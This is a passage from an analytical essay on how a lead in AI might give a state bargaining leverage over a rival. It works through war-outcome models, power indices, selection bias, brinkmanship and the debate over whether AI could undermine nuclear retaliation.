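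*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security officials, describes another possible source of jumps. Some moves in a military campaign look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later, such as a change in supply routes that leaves a force exposed. A side whose AI can plan far enough ahead will see these traps, and can set them for an opponent that can't. The advantage would appear suddenly when one side's planning reached the necessary depth.

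This is plausible for any single trap. But if some traps take three decisions to spring and others take ten or twenty, each improvement in planning makes a few more possible, and the total advantage grows gradually. The same is true of operations with many steps. A small gain in reliability can decide a war that depends on one long operation, but when a war consists of many operations of different lengths, the odds of winning change more gradually, because each operation becomes feasible at a different level of reliability.

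Pruet and colleagues also consider that the AI's capabilities might improve gradually as developers add resources, or abruptly, or that the AI might become extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, while staying ordinary in others. This last pattern would make jumps more likely in operations that depend mostly on software than in those that need new ships or aircraft.

### Why a jump may reach the battlefield slowly

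Armed forces have to buy new systems, connect them to old ones, train people to use them and test them before anyone will risk a war on them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought that AI's military impact depended mainly on this assimilation. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person served a feast while their jaw is wired shut.

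Their own example shows how far science could get ahead of procurement. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. By the time the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years ahead of what planners now expect at the end of that submarine's service life. But the leader would also have to build the new sensors and put them in the sea, and faster research would not by itself speed up its shipyards.

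How fast the leader fields AI matters because the rival will be copying it. Suppose both sides start equal, AI doubles the capability of each unit that receives it, and the leader equips a tenth of its forces every year. If m is 2, the leader needs a capability ratio of 1.22 to reach odds of 0.6. If the rival never copies, the leader gets there in the third year.

If the rival starts two years later and equips its forces at the same rate, the ratio peaks at 1.2 after two years and then declines, because the rival adds the same amount each year from a lower base. The leader's odds never rise above 0.59, and its threat never becomes credible. If the rival starts three years later instead, the ratio peaks at 1.3 and the leader's odds stay above 0.6 for about four years, which gives it that long to use its leverage.

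There are reasons to expect the delay to be short. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes AI as unusually prone to spread, even for a technology with both civilian and military uses. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) explains how smaller wars speed up this spread. After drones proved their worth in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and defences against drones. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange battlefield lessons and develop some systems together. A leader that uses its AI in a small war may learn to use it better, but will also show rivals what to copy.

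Some uses of AI avoid most of these delays. A system that plans operations or finds weaknesses in computer networks can run in existing data centres, and a government could start using it within weeks if it already had the computers, staff and legal authority. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this delay directly, as the time between a decision to use a country's computing power for national purposes and that power becoming available. A sudden gain in AI is most likely to change the odds suddenly in cyber operations and planning, while gains that need new hardware will probably arrive over years.

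### What a lead of several months is worth

Analysts often express the gap between two countries' AI in months. They take the trailing country's best model and find when the leading country first had one that scored as well on the same tests. This figure leaves out models that companies or governments have not released, and it does not show whether either country's armed forces use the models.

It also leaves out quantity. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country is far ahead. Pruet and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how much model output of a given quality a country can sustain. They roughly estimate that there are more than five million AI chips in the United States. They judge that only a few countries produce the most advanced models, but that many groups are close behind in quality.

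*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. The ratio form still requires a number, and converting a lead in months into a ratio requires an assumption about the speed of progress. If the leader is ahead by t months and the relevant capability doubles every d months, the AI ratio is 2^(t/d). With an eight-month lead, the leader's AI is four times as capable as the rival's if capability doubles every four months, but only 1.26 times as capable if it doubles every two years.

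This explains why some writers consider even a short lead so important. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay *Situational Awareness*, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if a rapid intelligence explosion takes AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The same lead would matter much less if progress were slower.

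The resulting figure is still a ratio of AI capability, whereas p depends on military capability, which also comes from ships, soldiers, bases and much else. One simple way to connect them is to write

M_L / M_R = F × A^b

where A is the AI ratio, F is the ratio of the two sides' other forces in the place where they would fight, and b measures how strongly military capability responds to AI. If b is 0.25, doubling the quality of a country's AI makes its forces 19 per cent more capable. Putting an AI ratio straight into a contest success function assumes that b is 1 and F is 1, so that twice the AI means twice the military strength.

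The eight-month lead, with capability doubling every four months, makes A equal to 4. If b is 0.25, m is 2 and the two sides' other forces are equal, the military ratio is 1.41 and the leader's odds of winning are 0.67, enough to make its threat credible in the base example. In a war near the rival's coast, where the rival's other forces are 30 per cent stronger, the military ratio falls to 1.09 and the odds to 0.54. The lead then gives no bargaining leverage, because those odds are too low to make the threat credible.

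Nobody has measured b, and it will differ between a blockade, an air campaign and a cyber attack. An analyst can at least ask military planners how much more their forces could do in a particular operation if they fielded AI twice as good by a particular date. The answers will be guesses, but officers can debate them more knowledgeably than they could a gap in benchmark scores.

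## Checking the odds against past crises and wars

Every estimate of leverage assumes that the side with more measured capability is more likely to prevail. Political scientists can test this assumption using records of disputes since 1816 and a standard score for each state's strength. That score predicts outcomes very poorly. Two researchers built a much better one from the same data, and their method is relevant to measuring a lead in AI.

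### The standard measure of power

Most statistical studies of war measure strength with the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A state's score is its average share of the world total across the six components. A state with 20 per cent of the world's military personnel and 8 per cent of each of the other five scores 0.10.

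Researchers commonly compare two states using the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both scores. If the leader scores 0.10 and the rival 0.05, the leader's ratio is 0.67. The ratio form of the contest success function gives the same number when m is 1 and CINC scores stand in for military capability. Reading the capability ratio as the odds of winning therefore assumes that CINC scores measure military strength and that an advantage in strength matters as much as an m of 1 implies.

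The six components of the score count equally, so a state gains as much from six more percentage points of the world's urban population as from six more points of the world's military spending. A lead in AI would hardly affect the score. New data centres would raise energy consumption and new weapons would raise military spending, but software that doubled the effectiveness of every drone would leave the score unchanged.

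Large, poor countries also score highly, although much of what they produce goes to keeping people alive. Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, whose work the same chapter describes, subtract the cost of subsistence from GDP and call the remainder surplus domestic product. Suppose two countries each produce $1,000 billion a year, one with a billion people and the other with 100 million, and subsistence costs $500 a person. The first has $500 billion left over and the second $950 billion, so the smaller country has nearly twice as much to spend on a war.

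### Predicting who prevails

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, confrontations where one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These include naval standoffs as well as wars. The ratio was barely better than random guessing.

Carroll and Kenkel then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same data. They entered each of the six components as a separate predictor instead of averaging them, and used machine-learning models to estimate how the components combine. According to *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, they filled in missing data several times with different plausible values, trained an ensemble of models on the completed datasets, and used the ensemble to estimate the likely result of a conflict between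 any two states.

The new score predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio, which predicted them very poorly. As a hypothetical example, if the capability ratio removed 1 per cent of the error left by guessing, a measure ten times better would remove 10 per cent and leave the other 90 per cent.

Carroll and Kenkel also reran 18 published studies that had controlled for power with a standard measure. Replacing that measure with DOE scores usually improved the fit, both to the data used in the estimation and to data held back from it. The improvement on the held-back data is more reassuring, because a flexible model can closely fit the data it was estimated on by fitting noise.

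Because both measures use the same data, most of the capability ratio's failure must come from how it combines them. Data on soldiers, steel and energy contain some information about who will prevail, but a fixed average loses most of it. This is mildly encouraging for bargaining models, which need the odds to depend on something governments can observe, but it gives little reason to trust odds taken directly from a ready-made index.

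*Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* (2015) estimates strengths from outcomes instead of capability data. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, a method often used to rank sports teams. The formula is again the ratio form with m at 1. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C twice out of three, the implied strengths are 6, 2 and 1, and A should beat C six times out of seven.

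The study found that moving first gave little advantage in wars between states but a substantial one in lesser disputes. This suggests estimating leverage with a single value of p for a full-scale war and a separate, higher one if the leader could seize an island before its rival reacted. The finding calls for some caution because states choose when to move and presumably prefer moments that suit them. The method also helps little in judging a new AI lead, because it estimates a state's strength from fights that took place before the lead existed.

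### Whether mismatches lead to conflict

Bargaining models also predict when disputes will arise. In 2008 Reed and colleagues used the standard measure of power to test Powell's claim that mismatches between power and benefits are dangerous. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the test with DOE scores and found, unlike the original study, that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has most of the power. In the terms used here, conflict is most likely when p is high and q is low, which is also when the leader has most to gain from a threat.

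Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, tested the idea differently, using 325 pairs of neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2011. They measured each country's military power by its share of the pair's troops and its political power by its share of the pair's combined GDP. In their theory, political power determines who gets what in peacetime. A country with 70 per cent of the troops and half the GDP has a mismatch of 0.2 between its military and political power.

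Without control variables, the odds of a new conflict were 8.9 times as high at the largest possible mismatch as at no mismatch. With three different sets of controls, the multiplier ranged from 8.0 to 12.0. Few real pairs have a mismatch close to the maximum, so smaller differences are more informative. The simplest equation implies that a pair with no mismatch has about a 5 per cent chance of starting a conflict in a given year. The chance rises to about 7 per cent at a mismatch of 0.2 and about 13 per cent at 0.5.

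Herrera and colleagues call these results illustrative correlations and leave causation to later work. A government that expects a war recruits soldiers, which would produce a mismatch before the fighting without causing the war. GDP is also an odd measure of political power, since many analysts use it to measure the ability to fight. Still, two teams using different measures both found more conflict where strength and benefits did not match.

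How much leverage a mismatch gives a state depends on whether the terms can change peacefully. In the baseline model of Herrera and colleagues they can't, so the under-represented state attacks whenever war costs less than it expects to gain. If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability of war equals the mismatch. A mismatch of 0.8 therefore gives an 80 per cent chance of war, compared with at most 25 per cent in Powell's model, where states can make concessions.

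When Herrera and colleagues let the two states bargain under the threat of force, with no later period to worry about, war disappears and political power affects the terms instead. They treat it as the chance, s, of making the first offer. If war costs each state c, the leader's expected share is

x = p + (2s − 1)c

With p at 0.7 and c at 0.1, a leader can expect a share of 0.78 if it makes the first offer nine times out of ten, but only 0.62 if it does so one time in ten. Influence over the institutions that determine who offers first can therefore be worth as much to the leader as a 16-point increase in its chance of winning a war.

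These findings are separate from an older argument about whether equal or unequal power is more peaceful. *The Balance of Power and War* shows that the evidence on that question is fragile. Using CINC scores for 1816 to 2014, it first compares the two states in each pair and finds that the stronger state starts more confrontations. Counting each pair once, and looking only at whether a confrontation begins, seems to point the other way, because unequal pairs have fewer confrontations.

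The author cannot explain the reversal, but both results could be true. Suppose two equal states each start two confrontations a decade, for a total of four. If a strong state starts two and a half and its weak neighbour one, the total is only three and a half, so the unequal pair is more peaceful even though the strong state is the most aggressive of the four. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, draws a related distinction between a country's size and power, which give it more ability and incentive to fight, and its preponderance over another state, which may keep the peace between those two.

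The effects are also tiny. In the first of the textbook's equations, doubling a state's power relative to its neighbour's raises its odds of starting a confrontation by about 6 per cent. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more dangerous, partly because they neglect how strength declines with distance. These studies do not help estimate leverage, because they are about whether states fight, not what the stronger one obtains.

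### Why wars are a biased sample

Even a perfect measure of strength might predict the winners of wars badly, because governments do not fight a random selection of their disputes. Legal scholars have studied the same problem in lawsuits, and Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* reviews the best-known account, by Priest and Klein. When both parties can see that a case is one-sided, they settle. The close cases go to trial, so as the parties get better at predicting verdicts, the share of trials that plaintiffs win should approach 50 per cent, however strong the average claim is.

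The same logic applies to wars. Suppose each government misjudges the balance of forces by 25 per cent in its own favour, m is 2 and war costs each side 0.1. If the two sides are equally strong, the leader estimates its chance of winning at 0.61, while the rival estimates the leader's chance at 0.39. The gap of 0.22 is more than the 0.2 they would jointly save by avoiding war, so no deal satisfies both. If the leader is four times as strong, the same errors give estimates of 0.96 and 0.91. The gap is then only 0.05, so a wide range of settlements would satisfy both.

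Imagine 1,000 disputes. In 800 of them the sides are lopsided, and the stronger would win a war 90 per cent of the time. In the other 200 the sides are close, and the stronger would win 55 per cent of the time. If every dispute led to war, the stronger side would win 83 per cent of the wars. But if governments settled all but 2 per cent of the lopsided disputes and fought over 20 per cent of the close ones, there would be 56 wars, 40 of them between close sides, and the stronger side would win only 65 per cent. A historian who looked only at the wars would underrate the importance of strength, because they would miss the hundreds of settlements whose terms it had determined.

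Stronger states may also demand more, which can further distort the record. A leader with a 0.65 chance of winning a war might ask for 0.6 of the disputed good, and one with a 0.85 chance might ask for 0.8. If war would cost the rival 0.1, accepting either demand leaves it 0.15 better off than fighting, so the two demands should succeed about equally often. A researcher who counts only successes will find that power made no difference, even though the stronger leader got a third more when its demand succeeded.

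Selection can be used to excuse a theory that predicts badly, so that defence needs limits. Steven Shavell, in an article that Klerman and Lee cite, argues that plaintiffs could win any proportion of trials. If the same is true of wars, the win rate alone is weak evidence for or against the bargaining model, whether it is near 50 per cent or far from it.

Selection bias cannot explain why the capability ratio did so much worse than the DOE score, since Carroll and Kenkel tested both on the same kind of dispute. Their sample also includes confrontations that ended short of war, which removes some of the bias. But it leaves out cases in which a weak state gave way before anyone made a threat, or never raised the issue. Herrera and colleagues avoid that omission by including the years in which their pairs stayed at peace, but they test when conflict starts. The Bradley–Terry approach is fully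 subject to the bias if it treats recorded contests as a fair sample.

A more thorough remedy is to model the decision to fight and the fighting together. Kenkel and Ramsay do this for military coalitions, according to a summary of their work, *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*. They link bargaining in a crisis to the effort each partner would then put into a war. But the estimates depend on having the right model of bargaining, which is part of what researchers want to test. Laboratory games avoid selection altogether, because an experimenter can assign the odds and costs at random. They can show whether people bargain roughly as the theory requires, but volunteers playing for small sums offer little guidance on how a government would value an island or a missile force.

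### Objections to the model itself

Some critics doubt that better data would help, because they think the model leaves out what decides wars. Armies with similar equipment can perform very differently depending on how they train, disperse and coordinate. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, stresses that weaker states can make victory more damaging for the winner, innovate faster than their enemies, or draw on a resilience that nobody can quantify.

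Defenders of the model can reply that all of this belongs in p, the leader's probability of winning, because the model doesn't specify where that probability comes from. Kitchen also prefers to think of power as the chance of prevailing. He notes that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it failed to achieve its aims. The reply is sound, but if analysts can revise p after every surprising defeat, no defeat can ever show that the method was wrong. To test the method, they have to record the odds before each event, and do so for enough events that luck evens out.

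Domestic politics is easier to include in the model. If the people who decide on war bear only a tenth of its costs, c_L in the base example falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the leader's threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.51. Politics in the rival state can also make a deal harder to reach. If giving way would lose the rival's government support worth 0.15 of the disputed good, the most it will concede falls from p + 0.1 to p − 0.05. The leader still insists on at least p − 0.1, so the bargaining range shrinks by three quarters. A loss of support worth more than 0.2 would eliminate the range. An analyst can make these adjustments only by knowing whose costs matter, which depends on the particular government.

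Misperception is harder to account for. The model can handle two governments with different estimates, as in the example of equal forces above, but adjusting p or c can't capture a government that ignores evidence or never considers what its opponent believes. It therefore makes sense to give the whole calculation less weight when a rival's leader hears little bad news.

The 2003 Iraq war shows how several of these problems can occur together. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, so a high p for defeating the Iraqi army would have been correct. But the base model ends at victory, whereas the United States then had to govern Iraq and spent years fighting an insurgency. An analyst can include the cost of occupation in c_L, but only if victory is defined as getting the desired political result. This matters a great deal for an AI leader, because software that helps destroy an army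 may do much less to help govern a country.

### An error band for the odds

For a leader 1.5 times as strong as its rival, a reasonable minimum for the margin of error in p is about 0.15 either way, though the evidence does not give a precise figure. With m at 2, p is 0.69, and varying m from 1 to 4 moves it between 0.60 and 0.84. If m stays at 2 but the true ratio of strength could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9, p ranges from 0.59 to 0.78. Combining these two errors, assuming they are independent, gives the margin of about 0.15.

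That seems a reasonable band for an assessment by people who know the forces and the theatre. An estimate from raw counts should have a wider one, perhaps 0.25, because the capability ratio has performed so badly. For the same leader, that band runs from 0.44 to 0.94, and at the low end the leader is more likely to lose than win.

The threshold makes the effect on the terms lopsided. In the base example, with the rival making the offers, odds of 0.54 bring the leader nothing, odds of 0.69 bring it 0.09, and odds of 0.84 bring it 0.24. The average of the three is 0.11, a little more than the 0.09 at the central estimate, because leverage cannot fall below zero. For the same reason, a central estimate just under 0.6 means that the leader probably has no leverage but might have some, so reporting zero would not be justified. If the leader could make a final demand, odds of 0.84, the top of the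 band, would bring it 0.44, and the width of the band would matter more than its centre.

Computing power and benchmark scores probably share CINC's faults. Kitchen criticises military spending as a measure because it counts inputs. Cost overruns and corruption raise the figure without adding capability. A count of AI chips has the same weakness, since it doesn't show whether a government can use them in a war or has trained anyone to do so. Spending on new data centres, like any annual spending figure, also leaves out what a country already owns.

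Benchmark scores look more like outputs, but revising a benchmark can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Kitchen recalls that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014 when statisticians revised how they calculated it, and that nobody thought the country had become nearly twice as powerful. Developers can also train models to do well on a particular test, much as American commanders in Vietnam concentrated on body counts once those became the measure of success.

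Carroll and Kenkel's algorithms learned from a long record of disputes how to combine measures such as troop numbers and steel production. Their method cannot be used here because no comparable record exists for states with a measured gap in AI. Any weight an analyst gives to chips or test scores is therefore a guess, and a composite index of AI power would hide that guess inside a single number.

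Kitchen recommends assessing power separately in each domain and asking what confers an advantage there, such as being first, the size of the gap or closeness to the frontier. A state that finds a flaw in a rival's network before the rival repairs it gains from being first, even by a week. In a long air campaign, a small edge in planning may matter much less than the number of aircraft. He also suggests using simulations to test whether an advantage on paper changes what an opponent does. A war game's results depend on its designers' assumptions, so it is worth running each game twice, with and without the AI lead, and relying on the change in the odds rather than their level.

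## Adding the costs of war, above all nuclear retaliation

A leader can be almost certain of winning a war and still gain nothing by threatening one if the war would cost it too much. Its threat is credible only if p − c_L > q, so the war must cost it less than p − q. For a leader that already holds half of the good, this limit is 0.3 when its chance of winning is 0.8, and it can never exceed 0.5. The limit is higher when the leader holds less to begin with. In a dispute over a proposed ban on the rival's training runs, where q is 0, a leader with a 0.8 chance of winning could credibly threaten any war that would cost it less than 0.8.

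AI can give a leader bargaining leverage by reducing its losses in a war, even if its odds of winning stay the same. Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.8 but suffer losses worth 0.35, mostly in ships and aircrew. War is then worth 0.45 to it, less than the half it already holds. If drones cut those losses to 0.2, war is worth 0.6, and a rival making the offers has to concede 0.1. An estimate based only on the odds of winning would miss this gain.

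### When the rival can strike back with nuclear weapons

Savings like these matter little if the war might end in a nuclear strike on the leader's cities. A rival has survivable retaliation if its nuclear forces could strike back after absorbing an attack. Let r be the probability that retaliation reaches the leader and D the loss it would cause, as a multiple of the stakes. The leader's expected loss from retaliation is then r × D.

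Take a leader that would win with probability 0.99 and would lose ten times the stakes if retaliation arrived. Leaving out every other cost, its threat is credible only if

0.99 − 10r > 0.5

so r has to be below 4.9 per cent. If the rest of the war would cost the leader 0.1, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

Now suppose that each generation of the leader's AI halves the chance that retaliation arrives.

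| Chance that retaliation arrives | Leader's value for war | Leader's share if the rival makes the offer | Leader's share if it makes a final demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −9.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | −4.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | −1.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12.5% | −0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6.3% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.1% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 1.6% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.8% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

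Four generations of steady technological progress cut the chance of retaliation from certainty to one in sixteen, but the leader gains nothing from them. With the fifth, it gains 0.18, or the rival's entire share if the leader can make a final demand. An analyst who watched only the bargaining terms would see no effect for years and then a sudden one, even though the technology had improved at a constant rate.

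*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) solves the same condition for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike. Leaving aside a fixed cost, this is (1 − π)D/π, where π is the probability that the strike succeeds. With π at 0.95 and D at 10, the prize has to be worth at least about 0.53. A leader that already holds half of the good could gain only 0.5, so the strike is not worthwhile.

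The limit on r depends much more on the size of the loss relative to the stakes than on the odds of winning.

| Loss from retaliation, as a multiple of the stakes | Highest tolerable chance of retaliation if p = 0.8 | If p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 49% |
| 10 | 3% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.49% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |

Losing several cities might be a thousand times worse than losing a reef, but only about as bad as losing national independence. A leader would therefore need near-perfect protection before it could use the threat of all-out war to win something small. But the rival is also less likely to use nuclear weapons over something small, which lowers r. An estimate should therefore set r and D separately for each demand. These limits assume that the leader cares only about the average loss. A government that gives catastrophe extra weight will tolerate less risk.

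Getting r low enough is hard because even a few surviving weapons can do terrible damage. If the rival has 100 launchers and an attack has a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, independently of the others, at least one launcher survives 63 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of any survivor under 4.9 per cent, the chance of missing each launcher could be no more than about 1 in 2,000. If the rival then built another 100 launchers, the chance of any survivor would rise to 9.5 per cent and the leader's threat would lose its credibility again.

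### When war would ruin both sides

The more a war would cost the rival, the more the rival would give up to avoid it, but if war would also cost the leader too much, the leader can't credibly threaten to fight and the rival need not give up anything. Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.8 and a nuclear war would cost each side ten times the value of the stakes. Each side would rather hand over everything than fight, so every division of the stakes falls inside the bargaining range. The status quo therefore stands, because the leader can't use the threat of war to change it.

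The formula for disputes in which failure to agree means war, p + ½(c_R − c_L), gives badly wrong answers here. When both costs are 10, they cancel and the leader's share is 0.8, the same as if both costs were 0.1, even though neither government would choose this war. The result is also too sensitive to small changes in cost. Raising the rival's cost from 10 to 10.4 raises the leader's share from 0.8 to 1, and nobody can estimate the cost of a nuclear war to within 4 per cent.

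The leader would benefit from lowering its own costs while the rival's stay high. If the leader's costs fell to 0.1 and the rival's remained at 10, a rival making the offers would concede 0.2, and a leader making a final demand would get everything. The debate about AI and nuclear weapons is largely about whether a lead could produce that asymmetry.

### Leverage from shared risk

Nuclear-armed states threaten each other even though neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that they can do this by making a "threat that leaves something to chance". For example, a state blockades a port or moves troops forward, knowing that events could escalate beyond its control. In such a contest, which he called brinkmanship, both sides face a growing risk of disaster until one gives way.

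The risk that a state will run depends on what it stands to win and lose. If winning the crisis would bring the leader another 0.5 and disaster would cost it 10, it will accept a risk f as long as

(1 − f) × 0.5 > f × 10

which means up to 4.8 per cent. If the rival values holding on at 1 and faces the same loss, it will go up to 9.1 per cent, so the leader gives way first. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed by 80,000 Hours with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called this a "balance of nerves" and contrasted it with the balance of power. He pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on issues that Moscow cares about enough.

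That calculation leaves out the leader's odds of winning a war. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) includes military strength. In its model, a state that commits more force to a limited conflict is more likely to prevail if the conflict stays limited, but it also makes escalation more likely. Strength therefore helps most when a state can use it without adding much risk of escalation.

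In a hypothetical example, the leader in AI holds half of a good worth 1 and is considering an operation to take the rest. Escalation has probability f and would cost the leader 10. If the conflict doesn't escalate, the operation succeeds with probability w. The leader's expected gain is therefore (1 − f) × w × 0.5 − 10f.

| Operation | Chance of success (w) | Risk of escalation (f) | Leader's expected gain |
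|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, without the AI lead | 0.3 | 2% | −0.05 |
| Limited, with the AI lead | 0.6 | 2% | 0.09 |
| Larger, with the AI lead | 0.9 | 6% | −0.18 |
| Limited, with the AI lead and the rival on higher alert | 0.6 | 4% | −0.11 |

Only the limited operation with the AI lead is worth threatening, and a rival making the offers would concede about 0.09 to prevent it. The leader gains this without doing anything to the rival's nuclear forces. In disputes between nuclear powers, threatening a limited operation seems a more realistic source of leverage than threatening all-out war, but the gain is modest and depends on keeping the risk low.

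The table's last row describes a real danger. Winter-Levy lists steps a state might take if it feared for its nuclear forces, such as letting lower-ranking officers order a launch or moving its launchers faster. Both make accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems when they are less confident in their ability to retaliate. A state whose AI lead frightens its rival may therefore find limited operations too dangerous to threaten.

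A state could also make a nuclear threat more believable by giving up the choice to carry it out or not. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested this with more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that an automated system would launch the attack, while others read that people would control it.

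Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made the parliamentarians nine points more likely to favour backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that greater uncertainty about the risk may have swayed them. A nine-point gap could also easily arise by chance if about fifty parliamentarians read each version and answered yes or no.

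Automation also does not require a lead in AI. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. A trailing state could do something similar to raise r, so automation may protect it at least as much as it helps the leading state. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would struggle to prove such a system existed, and would have reason to bluff.

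### What nuclear superiority has achieved in past crises

Military planners have long disagreed about whether a larger arsenal helps when both sides can retaliate. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that it does, because the state with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run more risk. In the brinkmanship example, cutting the leader's loss from 10 to 5 raises the risk it will accept from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent. Kroenig tested this on 52 observations of states in crises with another nuclear power. States with the larger arsenal prevailed a little over half the time, and states with the smaller one about 15 per cent of the time.

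*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found much less encouraging results for nuclear powers. It studied more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another hand something over or change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear states worked about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for other states. Statistical tests that allowed for other differences between the cases found no advantage from having nuclear weapons.

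The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. A state can prevail in one of Kroenig's crises by keeping what it already has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands for change. Both results could hold if nuclear weapons are good for defending the status quo but poor for changing it. Leverage is a change in the terms, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's question is closer to the one an estimate of leverage has to answer. But many of the targets in their data had no nuclear weapons, so Kroenig's sample is a better match for a dispute between the United States and China.

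Both results are too weak to base a number on. Kroenig's 52 observations include each pair of states twice, once from each side, so they contain only 26 comparisons, and recoding a few outcomes would shrink the gap considerably. The nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may have made larger demands, or received concessions without having to threaten anyone. When estimating leverage, it seems safest to assume that a larger arsenal adds none by itself, and then to check how much the estimate would change if the leader could run somewhat more risk.

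These crises also provide little evidence about a state that could reliably escape retaliation. The nearest case is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. Winter-Levy observes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the monopoly, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack.

### Whether AI could make retaliation unreliable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed case that a lead could lower r. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together: prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survived, and overcome the reluctance of the attacker's own leaders to use nuclear weapons. He argues that these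 things have been out of reach more because of their cost than because of physical limits, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

Missile defence matters to his argument because it allows the rest of the attack to be imperfect. Suppose the leader has a 95 per cent chance of success at each of four independent tasks that come before interception. At least one weapon would then get away about 19 per cent of the time. If missile defence stopped every escaped weapon in four out of five of those cases, the chance of retaliation would fall to 3.7 per cent, which is under the limit in the main example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a truly effective missile defence would permit a first strike that left some of the rival's weapons intact.

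Pimpale's estimate of the savings is harder to accept. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, and he supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he forecasts only a tenfold reduction, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million. The leader would then match the attacker's costs but gain no advantage.

Even a tenfold reduction would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies to show how much of their spending goes on work that AI might do. Research and overheads make up roughly half of the spending at one and 70 per cent at the other. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale replies that much of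 production is engineering and testing, and that defence equipment carries extra paperwork and staff costs. That could account for much of the difference, but his claim that the forecast needs no progress in robotics seems optimistic.

Fearon, whose bargaining model underlies this method, doubts that AI will remove the limit that nuclear retaliation places on leverage. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an enormous number of things would have to go right in an attack that nobody could test beforehand. The rival could respond in many ways, even without advanced AI of its own. It could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. It could also make some choices at random. For example, if a general decided by tossing a coin in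 private, no amount of intelligence could reveal the order before it went out.

Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries. He objects more broadly that if analysts may assume any ability that physics allows, no policy can be shown to be safe. This objection is fair against arguments that rely on unspecified superweapons, but weaker against Pimpale, who says what the AI leader would have to build and why it might become affordable.

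Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think the attacker needs near certainty. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so a single submarine that escapes could make victory meaningless. Coates, in forthcoming work that Patell and Guest cite, likewise concludes that the technical conditions make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely. As Patell and Guest describe it, the leader would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level, which is the same condition as getting r × D under the ceiling.

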